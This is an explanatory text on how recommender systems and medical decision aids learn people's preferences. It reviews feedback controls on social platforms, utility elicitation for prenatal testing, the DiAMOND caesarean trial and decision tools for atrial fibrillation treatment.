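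Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said that such tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. If the algorithm had learned from clicks what users wanted, they should have preferred the political tweets it chose to those in a feed sorted only by time, but they did not. The result doesn't extend to everything on Twitter, since an algorithm that ranks political tweets badly may still rank tweets on other subjects, such as football, well.

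Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's views. People may sincerely want to hear from their own side, so asking them doesn't remove the problem of one-sided feeds. The researchers recommend balancing engagement with stated preferences.

### Surveys, buttons and written requests

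A platform can survey only a small share of its users about a small share of what they see. YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, a scale it had earlier dropped for public ratings. It counts watch time as valued only if the video gets four or five stars. The company trains a model on the survey responses to predict ratings for viewing that has none.

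Any bias in who answers the survey carries over into the predictions. Suppose that, of 1,000 viewers, half enjoyed a video and half regret watching it. If 6 per cent of those who enjoyed it and 2 per cent of those who regret it answer the survey, the platform gets 30 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75 per cent of viewers were satisfied. More answers won't correct this if they come in the same proportions.

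Buttons let users object without waiting for a survey. On Netflix, a thumbs-down removes a title from the member's home page, though they can still search for it. The effect on other titles is harder to foresee. One of Variety's readers loved stand-up comedy but disliked Amy Schumer, and worried that a thumbs-down for her would make Netflix stop suggesting comedians. Burke had the same difficulty with people who dislike *Die Hard*, because the system has no information about what they object to. Netflix later restored some detail at the positive end of the scale with a two-thumbs-up option, which a former employee discusses in an article for Predictive Analytics World.

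Feedback buttons can also do less than their labels suggest. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Compared with a button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. Users who pressed "Not interested" and kept seeing similar videos could reasonably conclude that it was not worth pressing.

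Newer controls let people describe their preferences in their own words, whereas Movie Tuner's users could only use ready-made tags. In December 2025 Instagram began showing people the topics it had inferred they liked in short videos, and let them type in what they wanted more or less of. Threads, from the same company, introduced a feature in early 2026 that takes requests from public posts beginning "Dear Algo" and applies them for three days. The time limit suits a passing interest, such as a tournament, but someone who wants to see less politics permanently has to keep repeating the request.

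The comedy fan can now ask for stand-up without Schumer. But they still have to know what they want and write it down, and FlatFinder's users did that less often when the screen showed no suggestions. If the app accepted such requests, Ana could type "no more than two videos after eleven". If she then watched ten, the platform would have to decide whether she had changed her mind or was doing what she had asked it to prevent.

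## Prenatal testing and birth after caesarean: asking women for utilities

A woman decides about prenatal tests or how to give birth only a few times in her life. Her doctor therefore has few past choices to learn from, whereas Netflix can learn from what its members watch every few days, so the doctor has to ask what she prefers. Chajewska and colleagues designed a program that recommends a prenatal test after asking a woman a few standard gambles, and tested it on other women's existing answers. The British DiAMOND trial gave a simpler program to pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean, and followed them until after the birth.

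### What a prenatal test can gain or lose

When Chajewska and colleagues wrote in 2000, a woman who wanted to know whether her fetus had Down's syndrome could have one of two procedures. Amniocentesis takes fluid from around the fetus, and chorionic villus sampling (CVS) takes tissue from the placenta earlier in the pregnancy. Both can cause a miscarriage, and CVS carried the higher risk. Doctors can now screen with a blood test that doesn't endanger the pregnancy, but they still use the older procedures to confirm a positive result.

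Doctors often assumed that all their patients had the same utility function, so they advised every woman over 35 to have a prenatal test. Chajewska and colleagues thought such uniform advice was rarely right for all of these women.

To see why, suppose that in 1,000 pregnancies 10 fetuses have Down's syndrome, and that testing everyone would cause 5 miscarriages. Consider a woman who would end the pregnancy if the test were positive. Write m for how much worse a miscarriage would be for her than a healthy birth, and g for how much she would prefer a termination to having a child with Down's syndrome. Leaving aside the discomfort of the procedure and the value of knowing, a test suits her if

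10 · g > 5 · m

If m is 0.4 and g is 0.3, the two sides are 3 and 2, so she should have the test. If g is only 0.1, they are 1 and 2, so she shouldn't. Another woman might continue the pregnancy whatever the result. For her, g is 0 and can't offset the risk, although she may still want to know in advance.

In the researchers' model, a simplified version of one from Stanford, the woman decides which test to have, if any, and then whether to end the pregnancy once she knows the result. Each outcome combines the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy ends early and how, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. That makes 108 combinations, and more than 70 remain after removing the impossible or very unlikely ones.

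Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that interviewers in this field covered about 10 outcomes an hour, so asking about 70 would take seven hours. Interviewers also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

### Starting from other women's answers

The program starts with a distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier interviews. In the simplest version, each outcome has a separate bell curve that shows how highly women tend to value it and how much their valuations differ.

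In 1998, Chajewska had worked on another way to use earlier interviews, which sorted stored utility functions into clusters of similar ones and assigned a new patient to a cluster after a few questions. The doctor could then advise her as if her utilities were typical of that cluster. This works well for a patient near the middle of her cluster, but someone near the edge gets advice that suits other people better, and the method did not guarantee a limit on how much utility she might lose.

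The later method can keep the clusters without assigning each patient to just one. It represents each cluster as its own set of bell curves and updates the probability that the patient belongs to it as she answers questions. Chajewska and Koller found that three clusters fitted the interviews better than one or two, but they tried no more than three and warned that the database was too small to show the true structure of women's preferences.

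### Which gamble to ask, and when to stop

With a new patient, the program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best plan for both decisions, using the average utility of each outcome.
2. It estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one that is best for her.
3. If the expected loss is below a threshold, it stops and recommends the plan.
4. Otherwise, it asks the standard gamble with the highest value of information and updates the distribution.

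The expected loss of a plan d is the regret from the earlier sections, averaged over the possible utility functions instead of taken at its worst:

Expected loss(d) = average over u of [ max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u) ]

For the patient choosing between a drug and surgery, surgery has a maximum regret of 0.1. Its expected loss is only about 0.017, because surgery is the wrong choice for a third of the possible values of u, and usually by much less than 0.1. A doctor who accepts an expected loss of 0.02 would recommend surgery without asking the patient anything, while one who wants it below 0.01 would ask questions first.

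The prenatal model has too many possible plans to calculate this average exactly, so the program draws utility functions at random from the distribution, finds the best plan for each, and averages the shortfalls.

When choosing a gamble, the program can ask about any outcome, but for each one it needs to check only the chances at which two plans tie. Chajewska and colleagues also proved that, as one outcome's utility varies, the number of plans that can be best is no larger than the number of branching points and endpoints in the decision tree. The program already goes through that tree whenever it calculates a recommendation, so the extra work is manageable.

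Unlike a traditional interviewer, the program may ask only one question about miscarriage after amniocentesis and then move on if a more exact answer wouldn't change the recommendation.

### Two to nine questions

The test used utility functions from 51 women who had attended a counselling session at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Miriam Kuppermann and her colleagues had interviewed them for an earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and ran the program on the rest, using their stored answers as replies to its questions. They rotated the groups so that every woman served as a patient. They repeated the test for each maternal age, because the chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, and assumed that her preferences did not change as she got older.

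They tried two thresholds for stopping. The ranges below cover different ages:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions asked | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The clustering method needed many more questions. Its average loss was similar to the new method's loss at the looser threshold, but substantially higher than the new method's loss at the stricter one.

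The questions were also fairly easy, because most gambles were well away from the woman's point of indifference. The first was 0.41 away on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The program usually overestimated the expected loss, so it tended to ask too many questions.

A utility loss of 0.01 is equivalent to an extra 1 per cent chance of the worst outcome instead of the best. If a procedure causes 5 miscarriages per 1,000, that risk can lower anyone's expected utility by at most 0.005. The average losses at the looser threshold are therefore larger than any loss from the miscarriage risk that makes the decision difficult, so the stricter threshold seems much more appropriate here.

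The largest loss, 0.28, is too big to come from rare events. It probably reflects something that almost always follows from the choice, such as having the procedure or knowing the result. Taken literally, it means the woman would have accepted roughly a 28 per cent chance of the worst outcome to get the better plan. That may be true, but a careless answer in the original interview could produce the same figure.

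### What stored answers can't test

Chajewska and colleagues described the number of questions as well within what is possible in clinical practice, but they did not report trying the program on a patient. Answers taken from a database are always consistent. If the database puts an outcome at 0.8, the answer is "above" for every chance below 0.8 and "below" for every chance over it. A real patient might answer wrongly, and the program is as vulnerable to a single mistake as UTPref because, although it works with probabilities, it treats each answer as certainly true.

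The database also leaves out the people who had the most trouble with the interview. Kuppermann's study had 70 participants, and the database includes only the 51 who finished. Those 51 gave values for only 22 outcomes, far fewer than the model contains, so part of each "true" utility function must have come from an assumption.

Switching between outcomes takes a computer no effort, but a patient has to picture a new situation each time. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that a second question about the same outcome would be easier to answer than one that returns to an outcome discussed earlier. They suggest including this effort when calculating the value of information. The patient might then answer more questions with less effort overall.

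Stored answers also cannot show whether women would accept the advice. A woman who has just answered four questions about miscarriage and death may not believe that the program has enough information about her to recommend anything.

Kuppermann later led a randomised trial of prenatal testing, published in 2014, that used a different tool. Women used an interactive program that explained the tests and helped them consider their values, and they could have any test free of charge. They were about half as likely to have an invasive test as women who received usual care. This is good evidence that many women choose differently when they have better support. But the trial combined information, values clarification and free tests, so it doesn't show that the questions about values caused the difference.

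### The DiAMOND trial

A woman who has had one caesarean can usually plan another or attempt a vaginal birth, which may end in an emergency caesarean. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) notes that caesareans rose from 9 per cent of British births in 1980 to 21 per cent in 2001, and that national guidance told doctors to consider the woman's priorities if she had had a caesarean before.

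Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*, report a trial of 742 women at four maternity units in south-west England and Scotland. The trial ran from May 2004 to August 2006 and excluded women who did not speak English. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to usual care alone or to usual care with one of two computer programs. They balanced the groups by hospital and by the type of birth each woman wanted at the start, since many already had a strong preference.

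A researcher brought the program on a laptop, usually to the woman's home or workplace. The information program described what could happen to mother and baby under each plan and gave the probabilities in numbers and pictures. Women could return to it online. According to the ISRCTN trial registry, it did not explicitly ask for their preferences or recommend an option.

The decision analysis program described the same outcomes but didn't show their probabilities. The woman rated each outcome by marking a point on a line, which the program converted to a number between 0 and 1. It put these numbers into a decision tree, calculated the expected utility of each plan, and printed the plan with the higher expected utility as her "preferred option".

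Both groups received a letter at 35 weeks encouraging them to discuss the program with their midwife or obstetrician. After the clinic visit at 36 to 37 weeks, the women completed a 16-item questionnaire on decisional conflict, meaning how uncertain and ill-informed they felt about their choice. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Usual care | Information | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program showed probabilities | No program | Yes | No |
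| Woman rated outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Program recommended a plan | No | No | Yes |
| Decisional conflict, compared with usual care | – | 6.2 points lower | 4.0 points lower |
| Gave birth vaginally | 30% | 29% | 37% |

Both programs reduced decisional conflict, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the reduction were 3.7 to 8.7 points with the information program and 1.5 to 6.5 points with decision analysis. In Montgomery's protocol, a difference of 5.25 to 7.5 points is enough to distinguish people who make a decision from those who delay. The average reduction reached that range with the information program but not with decision analysis, although the two intervals overlap so much that the programs may have been equally good.

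The rise in vaginal births is less certain. After adjustment, the odds were 1.42 times as high with decision analysis as with usual care, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 2.14, so the result is consistent with no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect odds at least twice as high. A difference of seven percentage points would matter to a health service if it were real. Montgomery and colleagues therefore wrote that decision analysis might substantially affect national caesarean rates, though the trial doesn't establish that it would.

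### Did women do what the program advised?

These results compare whole groups, so they don't show how many women followed the recommendation on their printout. The type of birth also doesn't reliably show what a woman chose. The researchers interviewed 30 women in depth, and HEXI's *About the interviews and the DiAMOND trial*, a page on a University of Oxford website about people's experiences of health care, describes the 27 who agreed to share their accounts. Sixteen had decided to attempt a vaginal birth, but four of them had an emergency caesarean. Of the 11 who had planned a caesarean, two went into labour early, and one of those two gave birth vaginally.

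The interviewers chose women with varied experiences, so the missing percentage can't be estimated from their accounts, but the accounts do show how a recommendation could fit into a decision. In HEXI's *Women's experiences of making the decision*, a woman of 42 recalls that she was leaning towards a planned caesarean when she used decision analysis, and that the program recommended one. She liked that it was based on her own worries and wasn't biased towards natural birth. However, she made her final decision at about 36 weeks, when she was in a lot of pelvic pain. A researcher counting matches between advice and choice would record her as following the advice, although she might have had a caesarean without it.

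Many women had decided before they saw either program, some before they became pregnant. Others changed their minds repeatedly. A few booked a caesarean for after their due date but planned a vaginal birth if labour started first and went well. That is a sensible way to use information that arrives late, but a program that compares only a planned caesarean with a planned vaginal birth can't recommend it.

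Some women didn't want to make the decision. One, aged 22, said that staff kept telling her it was up to her, and that she would have followed a recommendation if they had given her one. Another almost wished that her baby would turn breech so that the doctors would decide. A computed recommendation might have relieved them, but the 22-year-old wanted to rely on the experience of doctors and midwives, and the program's advice came partly from her own ratings.

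A third woman suspected that staff expected her to end up with a caesarean and were only letting her try for a vaginal birth. She would have preferred them to tell her that the chance of a caesarean was 95 per cent, if that was what they thought. Hiding a decision tree's probabilities could make its advice harder for someone like her to trust.

### A mark on a line and a gamble with death

DiAMOND used ratings, whereas Chajewska and colleagues designed their program around gambles. The two methods are known to give very different utilities for the same outcome. The 51 women in San Francisco had answered both kinds of question, and Chajewska and Koller kept the two sets of answers separate, as if they came from different populations.

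One reason is that a rating doesn't ask the person to give anything up. Suppose a woman considers only two things: the slower recovery after a planned caesarean, which is certain, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that her baby dies in a vaginal birth. A vaginal birth without complications is worth 1 and the baby's death 0. She finds a slow recovery quite unpleasant, so she marks it at 0.9. The program then compares

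Planned caesarean: 0.9

Vaginal birth: 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.999

and recommends the vaginal birth by a wide margin. But as a utility, 0.9 means that she would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of losing her baby to avoid a slow recovery, and hardly anyone would. If a standard gamble showed that she would accept no more than 1 in 10,000, the utility would be 0.9999, and the program would recommend the caesarean.

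She could hardly have marked 0.9999 on the line, since even if the line were 10 centimetres long, that point would be a hundredth of a millimetre from the end. People also tend to spread their marks out, so where they place one outcome depends partly on which others are on the list.

If women in DiAMOND used the line this way, the program gave too much weight to common, minor harms and too little to rare, serious ones. That could have favoured vaginal birth, because a planned caesarean makes an operation certain, while the most serious danger of labour, a tear in the old scar, is rare. This could help explain the 37 per cent, if the increase wasn't due to chance. But vaginal birth has common harms too, so the error could instead have favoured caesarean.

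Gambles distort utilities too, because the answer depends on how a person feels about taking risks as well as on how bad the outcome is, and because people often give small chances of disaster more weight than expected utility allows. Both tend to push the utilities of ordinary complications up towards 1. Many pregnant women might refuse any gamble with their baby's life. Every complication would then score exactly 1, and the program would treat a sore scar and a hysterectomy as equally bad. The question could also upset them.

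A designer could avoid the most extreme comparisons by asking about the choice more directly, for example by asking a woman how high the chance of an emergency caesarean would have to be before she would prefer a planned one. That question uses risks she faces, but it works less well when the decision depends on several complications at once.

### Asking for values, or giving advice?

DiAMOND can't separate the effect of eliciting women's values from the effect of giving them advice, because every woman who rated the outcomes also got a recommendation. Rating alone may have helped. One woman said the decision aid let her compare the options and work out what she rated as the worst. It is equally possible that the women hardly cared about the ratings and were glad to get a recommendation.

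Comparing the two programs doesn't solve the problem, because the information group saw probabilities that the decision analysis group did not, and could review them at home. This may be why decision analysis did no better on a questionnaire that includes questions about feeling informed. A trial could separate the effects by giving every group the same information, asking two of the groups to rate the outcomes, and showing the recommendation to only one of those two.

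Decisional conflict would still be an awkward measure. A woman who hears that her ratings favour the plan she had rejected may become less certain, even if she has learned something important. A confident recommendation based on badly measured utilities could make her more certain. In San Francisco the researchers could calculate how much worse off a recommendation would leave each woman, because they treated her stored answers as the truth. DiAMOND had no comparable standard for judging whether a woman's choice suited her.

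### Newer tools

Later aids for women with a previous caesarean have also had modest effects on decisional conflict. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making*, a meta-analysis from 2022, includes an American trial that compared an interactive program in English and Spanish with printed brochures. Scores were 3.4 points lower with the program, a difference close to DiAMOND's result for decision analysis.

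Some newer tools ask women to think about their values without measuring them on a utility scale. The University of Aberdeen's *Plan-A Decision Aid*, a draft for women choosing between a planned vaginal and a planned caesarean birth, lets them open the topics that matter to them and describes the choice as weighing these up. Since 2021, national guidance has recommended that all pregnant women in England receive information about both kinds of birth, so such a tool has to suit far more people than DiAMOND's did, too many for a researcher to visit with a laptop. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, has helped to develop aids on pain relief, induction and mode of birth. Forty-six members of the public helped test them, and the aid on mode of birth went through four rounds of feedback.

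*An innovative web-based decision-aid about birth after cesarean for shared decision making* (Chen, Shorten and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Taiwan of a website that uses AI to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth and takes her through steps to consider what she values. A personal estimate could help the woman who wanted to hear about her 95 per cent, and it addresses a weakness of programs that apply average risks to everyone, but it doesn't measure how much an emergency caesarean would matter to her.

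Hospitals may also change their advice and care at the same time. *Perinatal morbidity among women with a previous caesarean delivery* (2026) describes a trial that randomised 40 Quebec hospitals to test a two-year programme promoting both person-centred decisions and best medical practice. The trial measured serious harm to babies, which matters more to most parents than a score for decisional conflict. But better medical care could reduce that harm even if the conversations about values made no difference.

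## Atrial fibrillation: a trial that dropped its utility questions

In DARTS II, a trial in north-east England, family doctors (GPs) put standard gambles to older patients during consultations. The researchers dropped this part of the trial after eight consultations because the questions confused patients. Women in DiAMOND marked a line instead of answering gambles, and Chajewska and colleagues tested their gambles only on stored answers.

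The patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. According to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*, the condition raises the risk of stroke fivefold, and anticoagulants (blood thinners) reduce that risk by about 65 per cent. They also make serious bleeding more likely. At the time of the trial the usual anticoagulant was warfarin, which requires regular blood tests and some care with food and other drugs. Aspirin was easier to take but prevented fewer strokes. Patients have time to think about this choice, live with it for years, and can reasonably differ about it even when their risks are the same.

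### Small differences that change the treatment

Before the trial, Robinson, Thomson and colleagues used standard gambles to measure patients' utilities for *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* (2001). They invited 180 people over 60, of whom 69 agreed to take part and 57 finished the interview.

| Outcome | Median utility | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Taking warfarin, managed by a GP | 0.986 | 0.948 |
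| Major bleed | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| Mild stroke | 0.675 | 0.641 |
| Severe stroke | 0 | 0.189 |

At least half the patients valued a severe stroke no higher than zero, the value usually given to death. Answers varied widely, and Robinson and colleagues advised caution in using them to choose an individual's treatment.

A simplified example shows how such values affect the choice. Suppose warfarin cuts a patient's ten-year risk of stroke from 30 to 10 per cent. Half of all strokes are severe, and on average they happen halfway through the ten years. Warfarin also adds a 10 per cent risk of a major bleed, from which the patient recovers within a year. With the median values, an average stroke costs (0.325 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.66. Warfarin then changes the patient's average utility over the ten years as follows:

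Fewer strokes: +0.20 · 0.5 · 0.66 ≈ +0.066

More bleeds: −0.10 · 0.1 · 0.12 ≈ −0.001

Taking warfarin: −(1 − 0.986) = −0.014

This patient should take warfarin, and so should anyone else with the same risks who assigns life on the drug a utility above about 0.935. In this case, the inconvenience of treatment affects the decision much more than the risk of bleeding does.

If warfarin cuts the risk of stroke only from 9 to 3 per cent, the gain from fewer strokes shrinks to 0.020 and the break-even value rises to about 0.98. A patient who values life on warfarin at 0.99 should then take it and one who values it at 0.97 should not, so the doctor has to find out the patient's value. In a standard gamble, the first patient would accept up to a 1 per cent chance of death to be rid of warfarin, and the second up to 3 per cent.

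### Three kinds of consultation

*Development and description of a decision analysis based decision support tool* (Thomson, Robinson and colleagues, 2002) describes the computer program used in the trial. It had three parts. The first derived the patient's utilities from standard gambles, and the second presented their personal risk of stroke and the benefits and harms of warfarin. The third fed this information into a Markov model, which does the sum above in finer steps. The model moves an imaginary group of patients between states such as well, disabled by a stroke and dead, and adds up the time they spend in each state, weighted by its utility. The treatment with the higher total is the better one.

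In a small feasibility study, older patients completed all three parts. They and their GPs were satisfied with the process, and decisional conflict seemed to fall, although patients did not always choose the treatment the model ranked highest. The program took time and training to use, so Thomson and colleagues expected only a few experienced clinicians to use it. In *Commentary*, Thomson and Clarke predicted that health care in the new century would depend increasingly on such tools.

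The trial compared three arms:

| Arm | What the GP did |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | Followed paper guidelines, based on the same decision analysis, and advised the patient directly |
| Short tool | Showed the patient their own risks on a computer and discussed the decision with them |
| Extended tool | Did the same, but also asked standard gambles and showed the patient the model's result |

The researchers randomly assigned patients to the arms, but a single GP ran each arm, so a difference between arms could reflect a difference between doctors. ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002) lists dementia and serious cognitive impairment among the reasons for exclusion, so they are unlikely to explain the confusion that followed.

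### The gamble in the consulting room

To value a mild stroke with the usual standard gamble, a patient has to imagine living with its effects, perhaps a weak arm and slower speech, and say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. The doctor then repeats the process for the next outcome.

Patients using the extended tool answered questions about treatments as well as illnesses. The gambles about treatment are odd for someone already taking warfarin, who has to say what risk of death they would accept to be free of a tablet they could simply stop taking. *Medical communication and technology* (Kaner, Heaven and colleagues, 2007) reports on 29 patients filmed during the trial, 24 of whom were already taking warfarin.

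| | Guidelines | Short tool | Extended tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations filmed | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Median length in minutes | 21 | 31 | 44 |
| GP's share of utterances before the decision | 60% | 65% | 64% |

The gambles took between 28 and 51 per cent of each extended consultation, most often about 35 per cent, or 15 minutes out of 44. An ordinary GP appointment lasted about ten minutes. The GPs did not become noticeably quicker with practice, though the one using the gambles had little chance to, with only eight consultations.

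### Why the researchers stopped

Alongside the trial, researchers watched consultations and interviewed patients afterwards. *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial* (Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) reports that this work, with 30 participants across the trial, showed that the gambles were confusing people and were unlikely to produce valid data about their values. Kaner and colleagues add that some patients were uncomfortable with the exercise. The researchers discontinued the extended arm in October 2003.

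The feasibility study had not revealed this problem. Its patients were satisfied and seemed less conflicted, but people can feel better after a long, careful talk with a doctor even if the numbers they supplied mean very little. The researchers would probably have missed the problem again if they had relied on a questionnaire about decisional conflict. They found it by watching patients answer the utility questions and then asking them about it.

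Eight consultations with one GP are too little evidence to rule out standard gambles for older patients, and better explanations or a simpler display might have helped. But the GP was trained, knew the program well and had far more time than usual, so the exercise would probably have gone worse in an ordinary surgery.

Part of the difficulty may be the kind of answer the model requires. In *Doctor-patient interaction in a randomised controlled trial of decision-support tools* (2006), Rapley, May and colleagues studied the same consultations and argue that patients had to turn their experience into something the tools could calculate with. Suppose a patient tells the doctor that she nursed her mother after a stroke and could not bear to end up the same way. A doctor can use that remark directly, but the program still requires a figure for the risk of death she would accept to avoid that outcome,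 such as 20 or 40 per cent.

According to later interviews, some patients also saw themselves more as research subjects than as patients. They were in an unfamiliar clinic with a doctor who was not their own. That could have led them to take the gambles less seriously, or to carry on politely with questions they didn't understand.

### Who did the talking

Kaner and colleagues also counted each speaker's utterances in the ten minutes before each decision. The GPs made 64 per cent of them, close to the usual 60 per cent in medical consultations. The GP who was supposed to give direct advice did not talk significantly more than the two who were supposed to share the decision.

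The GPs devoted 55 per cent of their talk to giving information and 7 per cent to asking for it, compared with averages of 35 and 23 per cent in medical conversation generally. They asked less than usual even though the consultations were designed to bring out patients' preferences. The count probably misses most of the gambles, which came earlier in the consultation, but it covers the period when one would expect a doctor to ask what the patient thought of the risks. There was so much information on the screen that the GPs may have spent their time explaining it.

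### Fewer patients started warfarin

The trial continued with the guidelines and the short tool and eventually included 109 patients. Thomson, Eccles and colleagues (2007), in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, report that decisional conflict was 0.18 points lower with the tool immediately after the clinic (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34), but the effect did not last. If they used the questionnaire's original scale of 1 to 5, the difference equals 4.5 points out of 100, about the same as in DiAMOND.

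The effect on treatment was much larger. Among patients who weren't already taking warfarin, 15 of the 16 in the guidelines arm started it, compared with 4 of the 16 who used the tool. The gap is too big to put down to chance, but one GP may have been more persuasive than the other.

Thomson and colleagues point out that the tool reduced the use of an effective treatment, which could lead to more strokes. But most of those 16 patients may have disliked the idea of warfarin enough for aspirin to suit them better, and patients in the guidelines arm may have been deferring to the doctor. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how much each patient minded strokes, bleeding and taking warfarin, which the extended arm was meant to measure.

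### Patients who did answer

Other researchers had more success in getting patients with atrial fibrillation to answer. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. Some used decision analysis. Others used a probability trade-off, in which the interviewer describes both treatments with their risks, asks which the patient prefers, and changes the risk of stroke until the preference switches. This finds the patient's threshold for warfarin directly, without asking the patient to consider gambles on death. But the answer applies only to that choice, so a new drug with a lower risk of bleeding would require a new interview.

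The thresholds varied widely. When the risk of stroke on aspirin was 1 per cent a year, about half the patients preferred warfarin, and at 2 per cent about two thirds did. In six of the eight studies, fewer patients would have taken warfarin than guidelines recommended. Fuller, Dudley and Blacktop's *Avoidance hierarchies and preferences for anticoagulation* (2004) similarly found that up to half of 81 older outpatients would decline warfarin after seeing its cumulative benefits and risks.

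Patients are sometimes more willing than doctors to use warfarin, however. *Patients' perspectives on taking warfarin* cites earlier work by Man-Son-Hing and colleagues in which patients often accepted the drug for a smaller benefit than clinicians thought worthwhile. The studies agree more on how much patients vary than on whether patients are more or less willing than doctors to use it.

Such differences count against uniform advice, as they did in prenatal testing, but a patient's measured preference may still be wrong. Protheroe calculated the best treatment for each of 97 older patients from their own values. The calculation favoured warfarin for 59 of them, and 31 of those (53 per cent) were taking it, as were 17 of the other 38 (45 per cent). Their prescriptions therefore had little to do with their calculated preferences. Perhaps the doctors had never asked what their patients wanted.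 But the figures would look much the same if the doctors had asked and the calculation was based on unreliable answers.

### Detecting and repairing bad answers

If a patient's answers give a mild stroke a utility of 0.6 and a severe one 0.7, at least one answer must be wrong. In 2003 Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow published a method for repairing such errors automatically. When the patient can't resolve the contradiction, the simplest repair is to give both outcomes the average, 0.65.

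This makes the answers consistent but may not make them accurate. Suppose the patient misunderstood the question about the severe stroke and would value it at zero. An average stroke then lowers utility by (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.70, while the repaired values give a loss of only 0.35, which halves the calculated benefit of warfarin. For the lower-risk patient in the example, this raises the break-even value from 0.98 to 0.99, so someone who values life on warfarin at 0.986 is wrongly advised against taking it. Researchers estimating a population average can exclude people with inconsistent answers, at the risk of bias, but a doctor still has to advise those patients.

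Many errors don't produce a contradiction. A patient who gives warfarin a utility of 0.97 when 0.99 would be right still ranks all the outcomes in a sensible order.

Utilities also depend on the method of asking. The time trade-off asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the condition, so an answer of eight gives a utility of 0.8. Both this method and ratings typically give different values from a standard gamble, though each method may still put health states in the right order.

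One response, proposed by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker in 2001, is to correct the gambles for known biases, such as the excessive weight that people give to small chances. According to a formula that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, someone who faces a 98.6 per cent chance of full health and a 1.4 per cent chance of death treats the chance of death as if it were about 11 per cent. Correcting for this lowers the utility of life on warfarin from 0.986 to 0.89. Once the other values are corrected too, even the higher-risk patient in the example should refuse warfarin. The advice has changed because of other people's average bias, and nobody can tell from this patient's answers whether they share it.

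Weak numeracy makes these problems worse. In 2001 Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues compared the utilities that 96 women gave for their own current health with how healthy they said they were. Among the least numerate women, those in worse health gave slightly higher values on the standard gamble, though this could have been chance. The gamble matched self-reported health better among the most numerate women, but still looked imprecise. Simple ratings matched self-reported health at every level of numeracy.

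In *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2020) classed 31.5 per cent of the patients in an American trial as having inadequate numeracy, based on the patients' own assessment of their skills. Just after discussing treatment with a clinician, only about one patient in ten could estimate their own risk of stroke to within 30 per cent of the calculated figure. The proportion was about the same among patients whose clinician had shown them the risk on a screen as a picture of 100 people.

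Researchers have continued to measure preferences across groups, where random errors partly cancel out. *Participant Engagement and Preference Study for Clinical Outcomes Associated With Atrial Fibrillation* (2024) estimated how important patients consider strokes, bleeds and other events, so that analysts of drug trials can weigh benefits against harms. Averaging does not remove a bias that most patients share, but the average does not have to match any particular patient's preferences.

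### Tools for conversation

Most later decision aids for atrial fibrillation leave utilities out. *Development of a tool to improve the quality of decision making* (Fraenkel, Street and Fried, 2011) describes one that gave patients individual estimates of their risks and prepared them to talk to their doctor about what mattered to them. The doctor and patient then had to combine the risks and values themselves.

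Kunneman and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, developed at the Mayo Clinic, with 922 patients. The clinician opens it during the visit. It shows how many of 100 similar people would have a stroke with and without treatment, then compares the available drugs on practical points such as cost, blood tests and how to reverse the effect if the patient bleeds. By then, patients could choose newer anticoagulants that don't need warfarin's regular blood tests. A patient who travels a lot might react to the blood tests, and one on a small pension might react to the price. As with critiquing, people respond to what they see instead of answering prepared questions about their values.

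The tool improved several measures of shared decision-making and made clinicians more satisfied without lengthening visits. It hardly changed patients' own reports. The average decisional conflict score was 16.6 out of 100 with the tool and 17.9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly every patient in both groups said the clinician had listened carefully, which left little room for improvement on that question. Rates of anticoagulant treatment did not change.

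*Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention among patients* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in a trial with 1,117 patients at six American medical centres. Some patients used an online aid before the visit, some saw a clinician who used one during it, some had both and some had neither. Compared with usual care, using both raised observers' scores for shared decision-making by 12.1 points out of 100 and lowered decisional conflict by 6.3 points. Patients also knew more about their condition. Again, visits were not measurably longer, and there was no important difference in the treatments chosen.

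These results look very different from the 4 out of 16 in DARTS II, but the trials had different control groups. The British group received direct advice to follow guidelines, while the American ones received usual care. In addition, 79 per cent of the patients in the Mayo trial had recently been taking an anticoagulant, so most had already decided whether to take one. The newer drugs also removed the need for blood tests, which had been one of the main reasons to refuse treatment.

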